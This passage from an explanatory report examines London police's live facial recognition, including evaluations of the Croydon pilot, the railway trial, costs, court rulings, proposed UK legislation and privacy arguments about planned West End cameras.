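A better evaluation would compare Croydon with a similar town centre that had no LFR over the same period. If C₀ and C₁ are the numbers of crimes in Croydon before and during the pilot, and K₀ and K₁ are the numbers in the comparison town, the estimated effect is:

(C₁ ÷ C₀) ÷ (K₁ ÷ K₀) − 1

Suppose offences fell from 2,000 to 1,790 in Croydon (10.5%) and from 2,000 to 1,860 in the other town (7%). The formula gives 0.895 ÷ 0.93 − 1, or about −4%, so most of Croydon's fall would have happened without the cameras.

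Offenders may also move to other streets, which criminologists call displacement. In the same example, Croydon had 70 fewer crimes than if it had followed the other town's trend. If the streets just outside the camera area had 40 more than expected, the net reduction would be only 30. Crime can also fall in nearby streets, because offenders don't know exactly where the cameras are. The Met evidently expects some displacement in the West End, since it plans to move cameras when crime shifts.

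Neither comparison appears in the results the Met has released. In January it promised to evaluate the pilot within months. It later told the civil liberties group Statewatch that its annual LFR report, due around October 2026, would include information on the pilot, according to Statewatch's *England*. There is no sign that the report had come out by early December, shortly before the West End cameras are due.

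Even a comparison with a well-matched town would not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers deployed with them. Each deployment puts a team of police on the high street for several hours, and extra patrols in crime hotspots are one of the better-supported ways of reducing crime. Static cameras make it unusually easy to test the cameras' own effect. The Met could send officers out on the same schedule every week, switch the cameras on for a random half of the days, and compare arrests and crime between days with the cameras on and off.

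### The railway trial that found nobody

British Transport Police, which polices the railways, used live facial recognition at London stations in 18 deployments from February to July 2026 and scanned more than half a million faces, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026). The system raised one alert, which was wrong, and led to no arrests. Big Brother Watch (2026) had reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that by June the trial had scanned 330,000 faces without a correct alert.

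BTP said that crime fell during the operations and attributed this to "the broader policing activity and increased officer presence" (quoted in Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Officers at the deployments made 13 arrests without help from the software, for offences such as theft and breaking court orders. BTP also mentioned four arrests of people wanted by other forces, which may or may not be among the 13.

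British Transport Police reported less crime during live facial recognition deployments that correctly identified nobody. The force did not say how much crime fell, and the signs about the cameras may have been enough to keep some offenders away, so this is modest evidence. But it is a good reason to doubt that the software caused all of the fall in crime in Croydon.

Correct alerts were probably at least 100 times rarer at the stations than in the Met's deployments, so the lack of matches was not just bad luck. In 2026 the Met's deployments raised about one alert for every 1,600 faces, a rate that would have produced around 300 alerts in the railway trial. The trial produced no correct alerts, and under a Poisson distribution the chance of that is at least 5% only if the expected number is three or fewer.

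The watchlist is the most obvious reason. BTP listed only people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. The Met also lists people who have missed court dates over much less serious matters, and more than half of the people it arrested in the year to September 2025 were wanted by the courts. If the lists differed only in length, BTP's would have had fewer than about 180 entries, compared with the Met's 18,000.

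BTP also said it had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. Jaffer took this to refer to the seriousness of the offenders, but the force more likely meant the similarity score. A very high setting may have prevented some correct alerts. Commuters hurrying through a station with their heads down may also be harder to recognise. BTP cannot easily tell whether wanted people went unrecognised or never came.

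Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, said that supermarkets using live facial recognition (LFR) succeed if the cameras keep thieves away, but police using it to catch people on the railway succeed only if they catch them. British Transport Police (BTP) described its trial as a test of how the technology works on the railway, and by that standard a poor result is still useful. BTP extended the trial to November and added Underground stations, starting with Victoria on 11 August, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

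### Independent research

Neither Fussey and Murray's study of the London trials nor Mansfield's accuracy test measured the effect of LFR on crime. Garbett says the Met expanded LFR without evaluating its effectiveness. She opposes the technology, but the Met's promise to evaluate the Croydon pilot also implies that the main evaluation had not yet been done.

Studies of ordinary CCTV give a rough idea of what to expect from live facial recognition. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas, 2019) combined the results of 76 evaluations, each with a comparison area. Crime fell by about 13% in the areas with cameras relative to the areas without. The effect was strongest in car parks, and the review found no significant effect on violent crime. Those cameras mostly ran all day, unlike the ones in Croydon.

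Johnson, Johnson, Topalli and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*. They compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020, as police forces adopted facial recognition at different times, and found that adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and serious violence. American police mainly use the technology to search stored photographs after a crime, so the study is weak evidence about live facial recognition. Forces that buy new technology early may also be improving in other ways, which could explain some of the association.

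### Arrests that would have happened anyway

Some of the people the cameras found would have been arrested without them, but nobody has published an estimate of how many. The Met says only that the people found "may otherwise have remained unlawfully at large".

The woman who missed court in 2004 had avoided arrest for more than 20 years, so police very probably would not have caught her without the cameras. The cameras' effect is less clear in the case of the man wanted for a rape in November, whom officers arrested within about four months. Detectives would have been looking hard for him and might have caught him anyway, but arresting a dangerous man even a few weeks earlier may prevent another attack.

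For people under court orders, the benefit of the cameras is an unannounced check. Police usually know where a registered sex offender lives and can visit him, so they don't need a camera to find him. In July 2025, officers in Lewisham stopped a man after an alert and found that he was using a private browser, which his order prohibited. He received a 20-month sentence. A home visit might also have caught him, but perhaps later.

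The Met could use its records of court warrants to test whether LFR finds people who would otherwise stay free. If it does, the time between a warrant and an arrest should have fallen most in boroughs with many deployments. Arrest counts alone cannot show this, because officers might have arrested the same people a few days later without an alert.

### Costs and officer hours

The 35 minutes per arrest measure only how long the cameras were running. If ten officers attend a deployment, each arrest takes nearly six officer-hours before anyone reaches a police station. With 20 officers, it takes nearly 12. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch told the BBC's Warren, in *More than 170 arrests in facial recognition trial*, that the Met's statistics "mask the many officer hours behind each arrest".

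The actual number of officers used in LFR deployments is not public. When Garbett asked for it, the Met said it could not give exact figures because deployments were "dynamic", and that it did not record the hours. The mayor told her that the force did not collate the costs of LFR either, because it used the technology to support wider operations. Nobody ever submitted a business case. The Met's claim that LFR makes officers more productive may well be right, but it would need figures for staffing and costs to prove it.

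After the early trials, the Met estimated that its software and hardware had cost £240,000 and had no record of staff costs, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. Those trials correctly identified ten people, so the equipment cost £24,000 per person identified. By 2023 the equipment estimate had risen to £500,000, but the Met has since made more than 2,000 arrests with LFR.

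BTP has published a fuller figure of £320,786 for its trial, which covers equipment hire and police staffing and comes to nearly £18,000 per deployment. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) also reported the cost. If a Croydon deployment cost the same, each arrest there would have cost about £2,500. This is only a rough guess, because the Met may pay less for its equipment and use a different number of officers. Whether £2,500 is good value depends on who is arrested and how long they would otherwise have stayed free.

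### From Croydon to the West End

Westminster's van deployments are a better guide to the West End than Croydon is, because in 2025 they took place at Oxford Circus, Piccadilly Circus, Leicester Square and similar sites. Campbell-Lange reported 34 deployments, more than a million faces scanned and 147 arrests.

| | Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per deployment | Faces per arrest |
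|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot | 24 | 470,000 | 173 | 7.2 | 2,700 |
| Westminster, 2025 | 34 | over 1 million | 147 | 4.3 | at least 6,800 |
| All London, 2025 | 231 | about 4 million | 1,130 | 4.9 | 3,500 |
| BTP trial | 18 | over 500,000 | 0 | 0 | none |

The number of arrests in London is uncertain. Garbett gives 1,130 for 2025, while City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* gives 801 for the same 231 deployments. The lower number may count only arrests that came directly from an alert. The Met had counted over 1,400 arrests since the start of 2024 by October 2025, over 1,700 by January 2026 and over 2,000 by June.

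Police in Westminster scanned about two and a half times as many faces for each arrest as in Croydon. The gap was similar in the Met's 2026 record, where West End deployments raised about one alert for every 3,900 faces, compared with one for every 1,600 across London. The most likely reason is that the West End is full of tourists, office workers and shoppers from outside London, few of whom are on the Met's watchlist. At Westminster's 2025 rate, 24 deployments would produce about 104 arrests, not 173.

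Static cameras may do better than vans did, as they seem to have done in Croydon. But Croydon also had the advantage of local suspects. Three quarters of the people arrested in the first three months lived there, and cameras have many chances to spot a wanted person who lives nearby.

If a wanted man walks down his local high street every day, with a 30% chance of passing during the hours of any deployment, and the software recognises him 79% of the time, there is about a 96% chance that the cameras will find him within 12 deployments. A wanted man who visits Oxford Street only twice in six months has about a 6% chance of being found, even with 24 deployments there in that time. A pickpocket who works on Oxford Street every day is more like the first man, even if he lives on the other side of London, but the software can find him only if police have his photograph and a reason to put him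 on the watchlist.

The effect on crime would also be harder to see in the West End. In Croydon, 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had happened in the borough, so arresting those people could plausibly reduce crime nearby. In the West End, more of the benefit would probably go to the places where the offenders live, which a before-and-after comparison of crime on Oxford Street would miss. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret because the street lost much of its traffic less than two months before the cameras were due, which may change the crowds and the opportunities for theft.

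## The law the cameras operate under

Parliament has passed no law specifically for police facial recognition. The Met relies on policing powers much older than the technology, on general laws about data, human rights and equality, and on its own published policy.

No Act explicitly authorises live facial recognition, but judges have found a basis for it in other law, and even the campaigners who sued the Met accepted that the force had the power to use it. A member of the House of Lords called the legal position a "legislative void" in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), which is a little too strong. "Vast patchwork system", a phrase from the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), is a better description.

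### Old powers and general laws

The police's basic power to use LFR comes from the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions. Police have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and the courts let them take and use photographs of people for that purpose. They need specific legal authority for "intrusive methods" such as entering a home or taking fingerprints or DNA. In 2019 the High Court decided that LFR was not intrusive in this physical sense. Holgate and Farbey recorded in their judgment that nobody in the Met's case disputed this.

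This distinction depends on how the police get the information, not on what it can reveal. A face template can identify someone much as a fingerprint can, but officers can take it without touching the person.

General laws limit how police use live facial recognition. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats biometric data used to identify people as sensitive. Police may process it without consent only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets one of a list of conditions, and they must assess the risks beforehand. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions could lead to discrimination.

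The Human Rights Act 1998 requires the police to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, including private life (Article 8), free expression (Article 10) and peaceful assembly (Article 11). An officer who photographs a street crowd does not normally interfere with anyone's Article 8 rights, but the High Court held in 2019 that live facial recognition does, because the software extracts data that can identify each person, even if it deletes the data a moment later. The police must therefore show that the interference has a proper legal basis and is proportionate, meaning roughly that the benefit justifies the harm and no less intrusive method would work.

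None of these laws specifies who may go on a watchlist or where a camera may stand, and a government code on surveillance cameras doesn't settle either question. The Met therefore has to set these rules in its own policy, which it can rewrite without a vote in Parliament. The courts accept this arrangement as long as the rules are public, clear and enforceable.

### The Bridges ruling

Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after the force used LFR near him on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of LFR had been unlawful.

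The main problem was that the rules left too much to individual officers. The force's documents allowed it to list people suspected of crimes or wanted on a warrant, which was clear enough, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The documents set no criteria for choosing locations. The court called these the "who question" and the "where question", and left the police to write better rules on both.

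Bridges also won on two other points. The force had not properly assessed the data protection risks, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

Ed Bridges, who challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal thought the effect on a passer-by who was neither on the watchlist nor stopped was negligible. It also held that the number of people affected did not give this harm more weight.

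The ruling gave police a fairly short list of problems to fix, but did not ban LFR. Most of the Met's current policy seems to be an attempt to fix those problems.

### The claim against the Met

Police stopped Shaun Thompson after the software confused him with his brother. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began their case in May 2024. Eleven days later the Met asked them to pause the case while it reviewed its policy. They refused, but a judge granted the pause. The Met accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and could make the force look more permissive than it meant to be. The Met had decided on the review in March, so the case was not the original reason for it.

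The claimants then redirected their challenge to the new policy of September 2024. They argued that it breached Article 8, and also Articles 10 and 11, because people might stay away from protests where police were using LFR. Carlo told the court that she had decided not to attend a demonstration at the King's Coronation because the Met had announced it would use LFR there, and that she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason.

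The legal question for all three rights was whether any interference with them was "in accordance with the law" (for Articles 10 and 11, "prescribed by law"). That requirement means people must be able to find the rules and foresee, at least broadly, how the police will apply them. The rules must also prevent arbitrary decisions, which the judges, borrowing from an earlier case, defined as those made from "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

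Two stop-and-search cases show what limits a police power needs to be lawful. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, officers in certain areas could search anyone on a hunch, and the European Court of Human Rights found that this power did not meet the required legal standard. The UK Supreme Court later accepted a similar power to search for knives and other weapons. Under that power, a senior officer needed evidence to authorise searches, the authorisation covered a defined area for a limited time, and officers had to explain each search.

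The claimants did not argue that the Met's use of LFR was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The claimants probably chose it because Bridges had won on the clarity of the rules and lost on proportionality. As a result, their strongest complaint, the number of innocent people scanned, was relevant only if it showed that the rules were arbitrary.

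### How much of London is a hotspot

The argument was mostly about where police may put the cameras. The policy defines a crime hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or how fast crime is rising, ranks in the top quarter for the local police command. Police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

The Met covers London with a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to opposite corner. It scores each hexagon by the number of crimes there over three years, how harmful they were and how many days had a crime. It then adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons, so that a cluster of thefts just across a boundary still counts. Oxford Street would cross about half a dozen hexagons, which very probably qualify.

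Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated for the claimants that the Met could use LFR in 85% of London. He put 47% of the city inside a hotspot and another 38% near enough to count as an access route. The Met objected that he had included back gardens and the River Thames. Utley then counted only roads and paths and got 62%. The Met's Lindsey Chiswick said hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where police could deploy LFR covered 7.6%.

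The low figure is somewhat misleading because it is a share of all the land and water in London, most of which pedestrians cannot enter. On the Met's numbers, about 30% of the area inside hotspots is usable public space. If the proportion is similar elsewhere, hotspots contain roughly a quarter of London's usable public space, excluding access routes. Much of the remaining difference from Utley's 62% probably comes from those routes and from places that qualify because crime there is rising.

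The judges thought none of this mattered to the legal question and refused to admit Utley's reports. They saw "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness. A rule can pass the test if it is clear or fail if it is vague, whether it covers one street or most of a city. This reasoning follows from how the claimants had framed their case, but it means the judgment sets no limit on how much of London the Met may cover.

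### Why the claimants lost

The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Holgate and Farbey thought it significant that the claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, could not name a specific safeguard missing from the policy. He had proposed several when he represented Bridges.

Squires argued that the Met could choose almost any busy place and hope that a wanted person would walk by. The judges answered that crowds are not a criterion for choosing a site. They accepted Chiswick's evidence that the Met had deployed LFR at a shopping centre with about 97 faces a minute and in Thornton Heath, in south London, with about nine, because both were crime hotspots. Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern gallery are busy but did not qualify. This is a good answer for London as a whole, but it offers little reassurance to people in the West End, which has both crowds and crime.

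He also objected to letting police identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which he thought too vague. The judges read the phrase as the force's accumulated knowledge, not one officer's instinct, and noted that this experience still had to indicate that the area was in the top quarter. They did not explain how experience could establish that ranking without crime data. The Met has plenty of data for the West End, so this is unlikely to matter there.

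The claimants mainly argued that people on the watchlist need no connection to the place where the cameras are deployed. A man who lives and offends in south-west London can be on the watchlist for a deployment in the north-east. The Met's barrister, Anya Proops, conceded that this was true of serious suspects, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders. For local suspects and many people under court orders, the type of offence must match the hotspot.

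The judges found this link sufficient when combined with the other limits. They reasoned that if police are already looking for some people at a location, adding others to the list causes "no more or less intrusion" for everyone else. That is not quite right, because each added image slightly raises a passer-by's chance of a false alert. The Met's false alerts are so rare that correcting this mistake probably would not have changed the result. But the list has about 18,000 images, and most of that small risk may come from images of people with no known connection to the area.

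Squires also suggested that the Met was using the same watchlist in different places. The judges agreed that identical list sizes were hard to explain as coincidence. But the claimants had not made the point central to their case, and it concerned how the Met applied its policy, not whether the policy was clear. A future claimant could raise it again in a better-prepared claim, with the Met's 2026 deployment record as further evidence.

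The court also refused to admit Carlo's evidence about police practice at London Bridge in February 2024, because it did not help the judges decide whether the policy itself was lawful. Carlo said she asked an officer there why he had tried to stop someone with a covered face, and he accepted that covering it was legal but called it "suspicious activity". If her account is accurate, officers were still trying to stop people for covering their faces years after the trials ended.

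The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, intervened in support of the claimants. It argued that the technology had advanced since Bridges and that the court should treat LFR as more intrusive, which would require more precise rules. The judges were not persuaded that anything significant had changed. They added that the cameras are not directed at ordinary passers-by, since the Met has no interest in these people unless the software makes a mistake.

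The judges relied heavily on the policy's proportionality test when they considered protests. The officer who authorises each deployment must apply this test and consider whether the cameras could discourage people from joining a demonstration. The more people a deployment affects, the harder it should be to justify. Squires called the test little more than a restatement of the law. The judges thought it gave officers practical guidance and was a "real and effective safeguard", in the words of the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

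That may be true, but the case produced little evidence of how the safeguard works in practice. The judges saw a blank application form but no completed ones. Records of how often authorising officers refuse or change requests, and why, would show much more.

The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful, but called the submissions on this point "thin". They had an unchallenged summary of the National Physical Laboratory's finding that errors did not differ significantly by race or sex. They did not mention the high share of Black people among the Met's false alerts in their judgment. A claim under the Equality Act could bring this before a court, and the Met would then have to show that it had investigated the pattern properly.

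### From vans to lampposts

The judgment describes LFR cameras as "generally moveable rather than fixed". The judges did not address permanent systems, so no court has ruled on static cameras.

Most of the reasoning would probably still apply to cameras on lampposts. The rules on hotspots, watchlists and authorisation don't depend on using a van. An officer applies to use LFR at a particular place and time, which is as easy to do for a lamppost camera as for a vehicle. The policy's rules on publicity mention police vehicles, but they also allow hoardings with signs. If the Met authorises every West End deployment separately, as it says it did in Croydon, a court would very likely find the rules as clear as before, but a camera that ran continuously would fit the policy badly.

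Proportionality is a more serious difficulty. A van might scan a shop assistant on Oxford Street a few times a year, while a static camera could scan her on every shift. The Court of Appeal called the effect on Bridges negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. It did not decide whether the effect on one person grows when police scan her hundreds of times. A court might still call that effect small, since the software deletes her template each time, but she would have a much stronger argument than Bridges did that the interference was real.

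The policy requires officers to consider the number of cameras and how much they cover. It treats privacy expectations as lower on a busy central London street than in a quiet park, which helps the Met on Oxford Street. But it also lists clinics and places of worship as sensitive, and Soho has both, including a well-known sexual health clinic on Dean Street. Officers can keep both vans and static cameras away from such places, but for a static camera they have to consider this before choosing the lamppost.

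Static cameras would also let the police use live facial recognition in more places. Chiswick explained that even the 7.6% figure was too high because narrow pavements and bins can prevent the police from using a van. Those obstacles affect a camera on a post much less.

### The appeal

Carlo said after the ruling that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Nine days after the judgment, her organisation, Big Brother Watch, was asking supporters for money towards the case in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). An appeal of this kind needs a court's permission. As of 5 December 2026, there is no known decision on permission or hearing date, so the High Court's ruling stands.

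The claimants could argue that the judges required too little clarity in the rules, or that they underestimated how intrusive LFR has become. They would find it harder to introduce proportionality, which they chose not to raise the first time. A new claimant repeatedly scanned by a static camera might have a better chance of getting a ruling on that.

Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* describes a catch-22 for campaigners. Courts treat the wider questions about LFR as a matter for Parliament, but Parliament has not settled them, and the police keep using the technology in the meantime. The judges were right that it was not their role to decide whether LFR is good policing. That makes the promised legislation more important, since it is the most likely way to limit the scale of LFR use.

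### A promised law, but no bill yet

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The department asked which technologies a new law should cover, when police should be able to use them and who should oversee them.

The government had still not published a response by the King's Speech in May, which sets out its plans for new laws. In July, a House of Lords committee questioned the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, about the delay. She said the framework was still being refined to keep pace with the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

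The Home Office published its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on 4 November. The government promised specific legal powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use the technology, a legal code of practice, and independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new independent body would take over the work of existing watchdogs and check that forces follow the rules. In extreme cases, it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

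The government plans to put these measures in a Police Reform Bill. The bill had not yet reached Parliament on 17 November, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The government is not known to have introduced it since, and has published no text. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including LFR (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee can question ministers and recommend changes, but it cannot impose rules on the Met.

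If the Met meets its December deadline, the West End cameras will almost certainly start under the current rules. A bill usually takes months to get through Parliament, and the government would still have to write the code of practice with a regulator that does not yet exist. The cameras could easily run for a year or more before any new rules apply to them.

### What the law might change in the West End

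The Home Office says police use of LFR under the new law must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that it happens only "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". This wording restricts when and where police may use the technology, but does not clearly limit the watchlist to wanted criminals, as some coverage suggested the law would.

In the same announcement, ministers praise officers for using LFR to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, seven of whom they arrested for breaking their restrictions. Police were presumably not seeking to arrest most of the other 79. Since ministers publicised this result, they probably do not intend to remove such people from watchlists, although the bill could still be stricter.

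On Oxford Street, the condition about wanted people would rule out almost no deployments. West End deployments in 2026 raised about one alert for every 3,900 faces, so a deployment that scanned 20,000 people would produce about five on average. The chance of getting none would be below 1%. Not everyone on the list is wanted for arrest, but officers could nearly always say truthfully that wanted people "could be present".

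A tougher version would require officers to have a reason to expect particular people at the location. The Met's policy already allows deployments based on such specific intelligence, but the force hardly uses this category compared with crime hotspots. If the bill required this intelligence for every deployment, the West End plan could not continue in its present form. In Bridges, Squires had asked for an intermediate test, a real probability that wanted people would be at the location, but the courts did not consider it necessary. The word "could" suggests that the government wants a weaker requirement than Squires did.

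The other promises might change more. A watchdog with the right to inspect the system could check whether the Met deletes faces and watchlists, which nobody outside the force has publicly verified. A testing rule could make the Met investigate the racial pattern in its false alerts, depending on whether the law requires tests during real deployments or only in trials. The code of practice could limit how long a camera stays in one place or how many hours it runs, but the government has proposed neither.

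William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but has listed several gaps in it. He wants to know which safeguards will be in the Act and which only in the code, how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body will have enough money. The choice between Act and code matters because a government can usually change a code much more easily than an Act.

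### The regulators

No regulator has called for a complete ban on police LFR, but regulators disagree about how much is wrong with the present rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the most comfortable with the rules. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (February 2026) supports police facial recognition if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent and has effective safeguards. The ICO also wants data protection law to remain central under any new system.

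The ICO can already audit a police force and order it to stop unlawful processing, so a new watchdog might duplicate that work or leave each body waiting for the other to act. Webster warned about the same risk.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission accepts that live facial recognition (LFR) can help prevent crime. In its evidence to the High Court, it asked for clear rules that restrict LFR to cases where it is necessary and proportionate, and for a higher standard of justification for using it at protests.

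Its statistician also analysed 130 Met deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, which scanned about 1.7 million people. The average watchlist had 15,537 entries, and each deployment made about nine positive identifications on average, equal to 0.06% of the list. This percentage is a poor measure of proportionality because it would rise if the Met deleted people who were unlikely to be nearby, even if the cameras caught no one else. The number of people scanned for each useful arrest is a better measure.

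Webster used stronger language than the ICO. He wrote that LFR and similar technologies are "intrusive and conflict directly with fundamental human rights", and that he had seen forces use LFR in different ways. This variation is a weakness of relying on local policies, because a person's rights in practice will still depend on which force is running the camera, even if a court finds each policy clear enough.

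### The European Union's rule

The European Union restricts police LFR much more tightly. Its AI Act of 2024, which does not apply in Britain, bans police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, with three exceptions. The ban took effect in February 2025.

Police may use the technology to search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

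Under this rule, the Met could use the cameras to look for a named rape suspect on Oxford Street if it had good reason to search there, but it could not scan Christmas shoppers for everyone with an outstanding warrant. Ordinary shoplifting would never justify a deployment. Someone outside the force would also have to approve the deployment, whereas a Met superintendent can authorise one today.

The Green MP Siân Berry asked Mahmood in January 2026 whether Britain's new law would match the EU's, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform White Paper Debate* (2026). The November proposals fall well short of the EU's law because they include no list of serious crimes and no requirement for a judge's approval.

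The EU rule is also only a minimum standard. Police in a member state cannot use any of the exceptions until that country passes a law allowing it, and each country can permit less or keep the ban complete.

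## Privacy, public opinion and who decides

The main objection to the West End cameras would still stand if the software never made a mistake. When newspapers reported the plans for Oxford Street in August, Big Brother Watch (2026) compared a face scan with a fingerprint. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. A face template identifies a person, as a fingerprint does.
2. Police may not take the fingerprints of people they don't suspect of anything.
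3. Collecting the information from a distance makes it no less intrusive.
4. So police should not scan the face of everyone on a street.

Faces are less distinctive than fingerprints. Identical twins have different fingerprints, but NeoFace gave a pair of twins a score typical of two images of the same person, and the Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother. This hardly helps the police, because a less distinctive identifier leads to more mistakes about innocent people. People also know when an officer takes their fingerprints, but some of the several thousand people who passed the Croydon cameras each hour presumably never noticed the scan.

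The claim about the law is mostly right, but an officer has to stop someone to take their fingerprints, and police often keep the prints. Most people who pass an LFR camera aren't stopped, and the Met says it deletes the template of anyone who doesn't match. The Met's Lindsey Chiswick told Reuters that the comparison was "very, very fleeting" and that the template was then "destroyed forever".

Suppose a department store's door handles read every customer's fingerprints, compared them with those of 18,000 people on a police list and deleted them within a second. Anyone who would still object should probably object to the cameras too, since deleting the data did not remove the problem. If people would not mind the door handles, they dislike ordinary fingerprinting only because of the stop and the stored record, so comparing LFR with fingerprinting gives them little reason to oppose it.

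Garbett argues that LFR reverses the presumption of innocence and compares walking past a camera to standing in an identification parade, although the innocent people in a parade have agreed to stand there. Strictly, the presumption of innocence is a rule about criminal trials, and LFR doesn't change it. Her broader point is that police should leave people alone unless they have a reason not to. Britain already makes exceptions to this, such as automatic number plate recognition (ANPR), which checks every passing car against police lists. Police can keep ANPR records for up to a year, much longer than an unmatched face template, but people can avoid ANPR by leaving their car at home.

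Supporters of LFR can reply that officers have always looked for wanted faces. A constable with a sheet of photographs looks at everyone who walks by and needs no suspicion to do so. This is a good answer to the claim that merely comparing a face with a picture is wrong. It is a weaker defence of a list of 18,000 people, because officers relying on memory have to choose the few they most want to find.

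Rowley has made a similar comparison with CCTV. He said Britain has had decades of investment in it and "people are used to that as an idea", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Ordinary CCTV cameras do not check who people are, however, and although people may well get used to LFR too, that would not mean they had agreed to it.

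### Whether people can avoid the cameras

Thompson and Carlo argued in court that permanent cameras would make it "impossible" for Londoners to move about freely without having their faces scanned, according to Local Government Lawyer. The judges left that question open. "Impossible" is too strong if the cameras work only during deployments, but some people would have much less choice than others about being scanned.

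People who work near a camera can avoid it less easily than tourists, who can take another street. A shop assistant who works five days a week might pass the same camera twice a day. If each deployment lasts four hours and starts at a random time within a 12-hour day, the software would scan her about 11 times in six months at the Croydon rate of 24 deployments. That would rise to nearly 90 times if the Met ran a deployment every day.

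Static cameras are harder to notice than vans, but they could be easier to avoid because people can learn where they are, whereas a van can turn up anywhere. The Met could publish a map and a timetable, but wanted people could use them too. It already accepts some of this risk by putting up signs. But signs help only people who see them in time, and if a camera covered the exit of an Underground station, passengers might have no other convenient way out.

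Big Brother Watch's Jack Coulson told Computer Weekly, "To see a play, you must now pay with your privacy." That would be true only for theatregoers who pass the cameras during a deployment, and the Met has not said whether it will run deployments in the evenings.

### Whether scanning keeps people away

LFR might also discourage people from going to protests, clinics, bars or places of worship. Carlo told the High Court that she had stayed away from a demonstration because of it, but one campaigner's decision is weak evidence of how other people would behave. Computer Weekly mentions a recent UN study which found that digital surveillance, real or perceived, has a chilling effect on behaviour. The article doesn't give the study's title, method or figures, so it can't be used to estimate how many people a camera would deter from going to Oxford Street.

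In May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, at an anti-immigration march in central London, according to Reuters. The force said it had intelligence that someone attending might be a threat to the public. It put the cameras at approach points rather than on the route, which probably made little difference to marchers, since they could still be scanned on their way there. In a Public First poll of adults in London, about 13% said they had attended a protest in the past year, as did 21% of those aged 18 to 24 (*Polling Headlines*, 2026).

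Soho is a centre of gay nightlife. Trust in the Met was 14 percentage points lower among LGBT+ Londoners than among others in the year to March 2026, according to the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC, 2026). People who distrust a force have more reason to avoid its cameras, so the cameras could plausibly deter some LGBT+ people from going to Soho, but nobody seems to have measured this.

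Reuters saw few people who appeared concerned at the deployment in Victoria. This is weak evidence that the cameras don't keep people away, because anyone they had put off would not have been there. The businesses that support live facial recognition presumably don't expect it to drive away many customers, which is slightly better evidence, at least about shoppers. If the Met tested the cameras' effect on crime by using them on randomly chosen days, with signs up only on those days, it could also count pedestrians to see whether fewer people came.

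### From temporary sites to permanent ones

Critics also worry that a temporary scheme will become permanent or acquire new purposes. The Met's record gives some basis for this concern. It went from trials to regular use and from cameras on vans to cameras on lampposts. After a pilot in Croydon, it used the same cameras for ordinary deployments. Its watchlists have more than doubled since 2022. In a London Assembly statement, Garbett said she had to force the Mayor to disclose the trial of handheld facial recognition, and that the Met still said on its website that it did not use it.

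Westminster City Council is also considering using AI on its own CCTV. Cabinet member Caroline Sargent told Local Government Lawyer that the council would look at software to "anticipate/flag activities that are suspicious". This is separate from LFR, but people on the same street could eventually be subject to both.

Once the posts, power supply and network are in place, it becomes cheaper to run more deployments or add another purpose. People who accept the present plan might therefore still want a legal limit on it, although this doesn't show that the next step would be wrong. Expansion is not necessarily abuse, and some of the Met's rules, including its threshold for alerts, have become stricter as its use of the cameras has grown.

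### Where the 80% comes from

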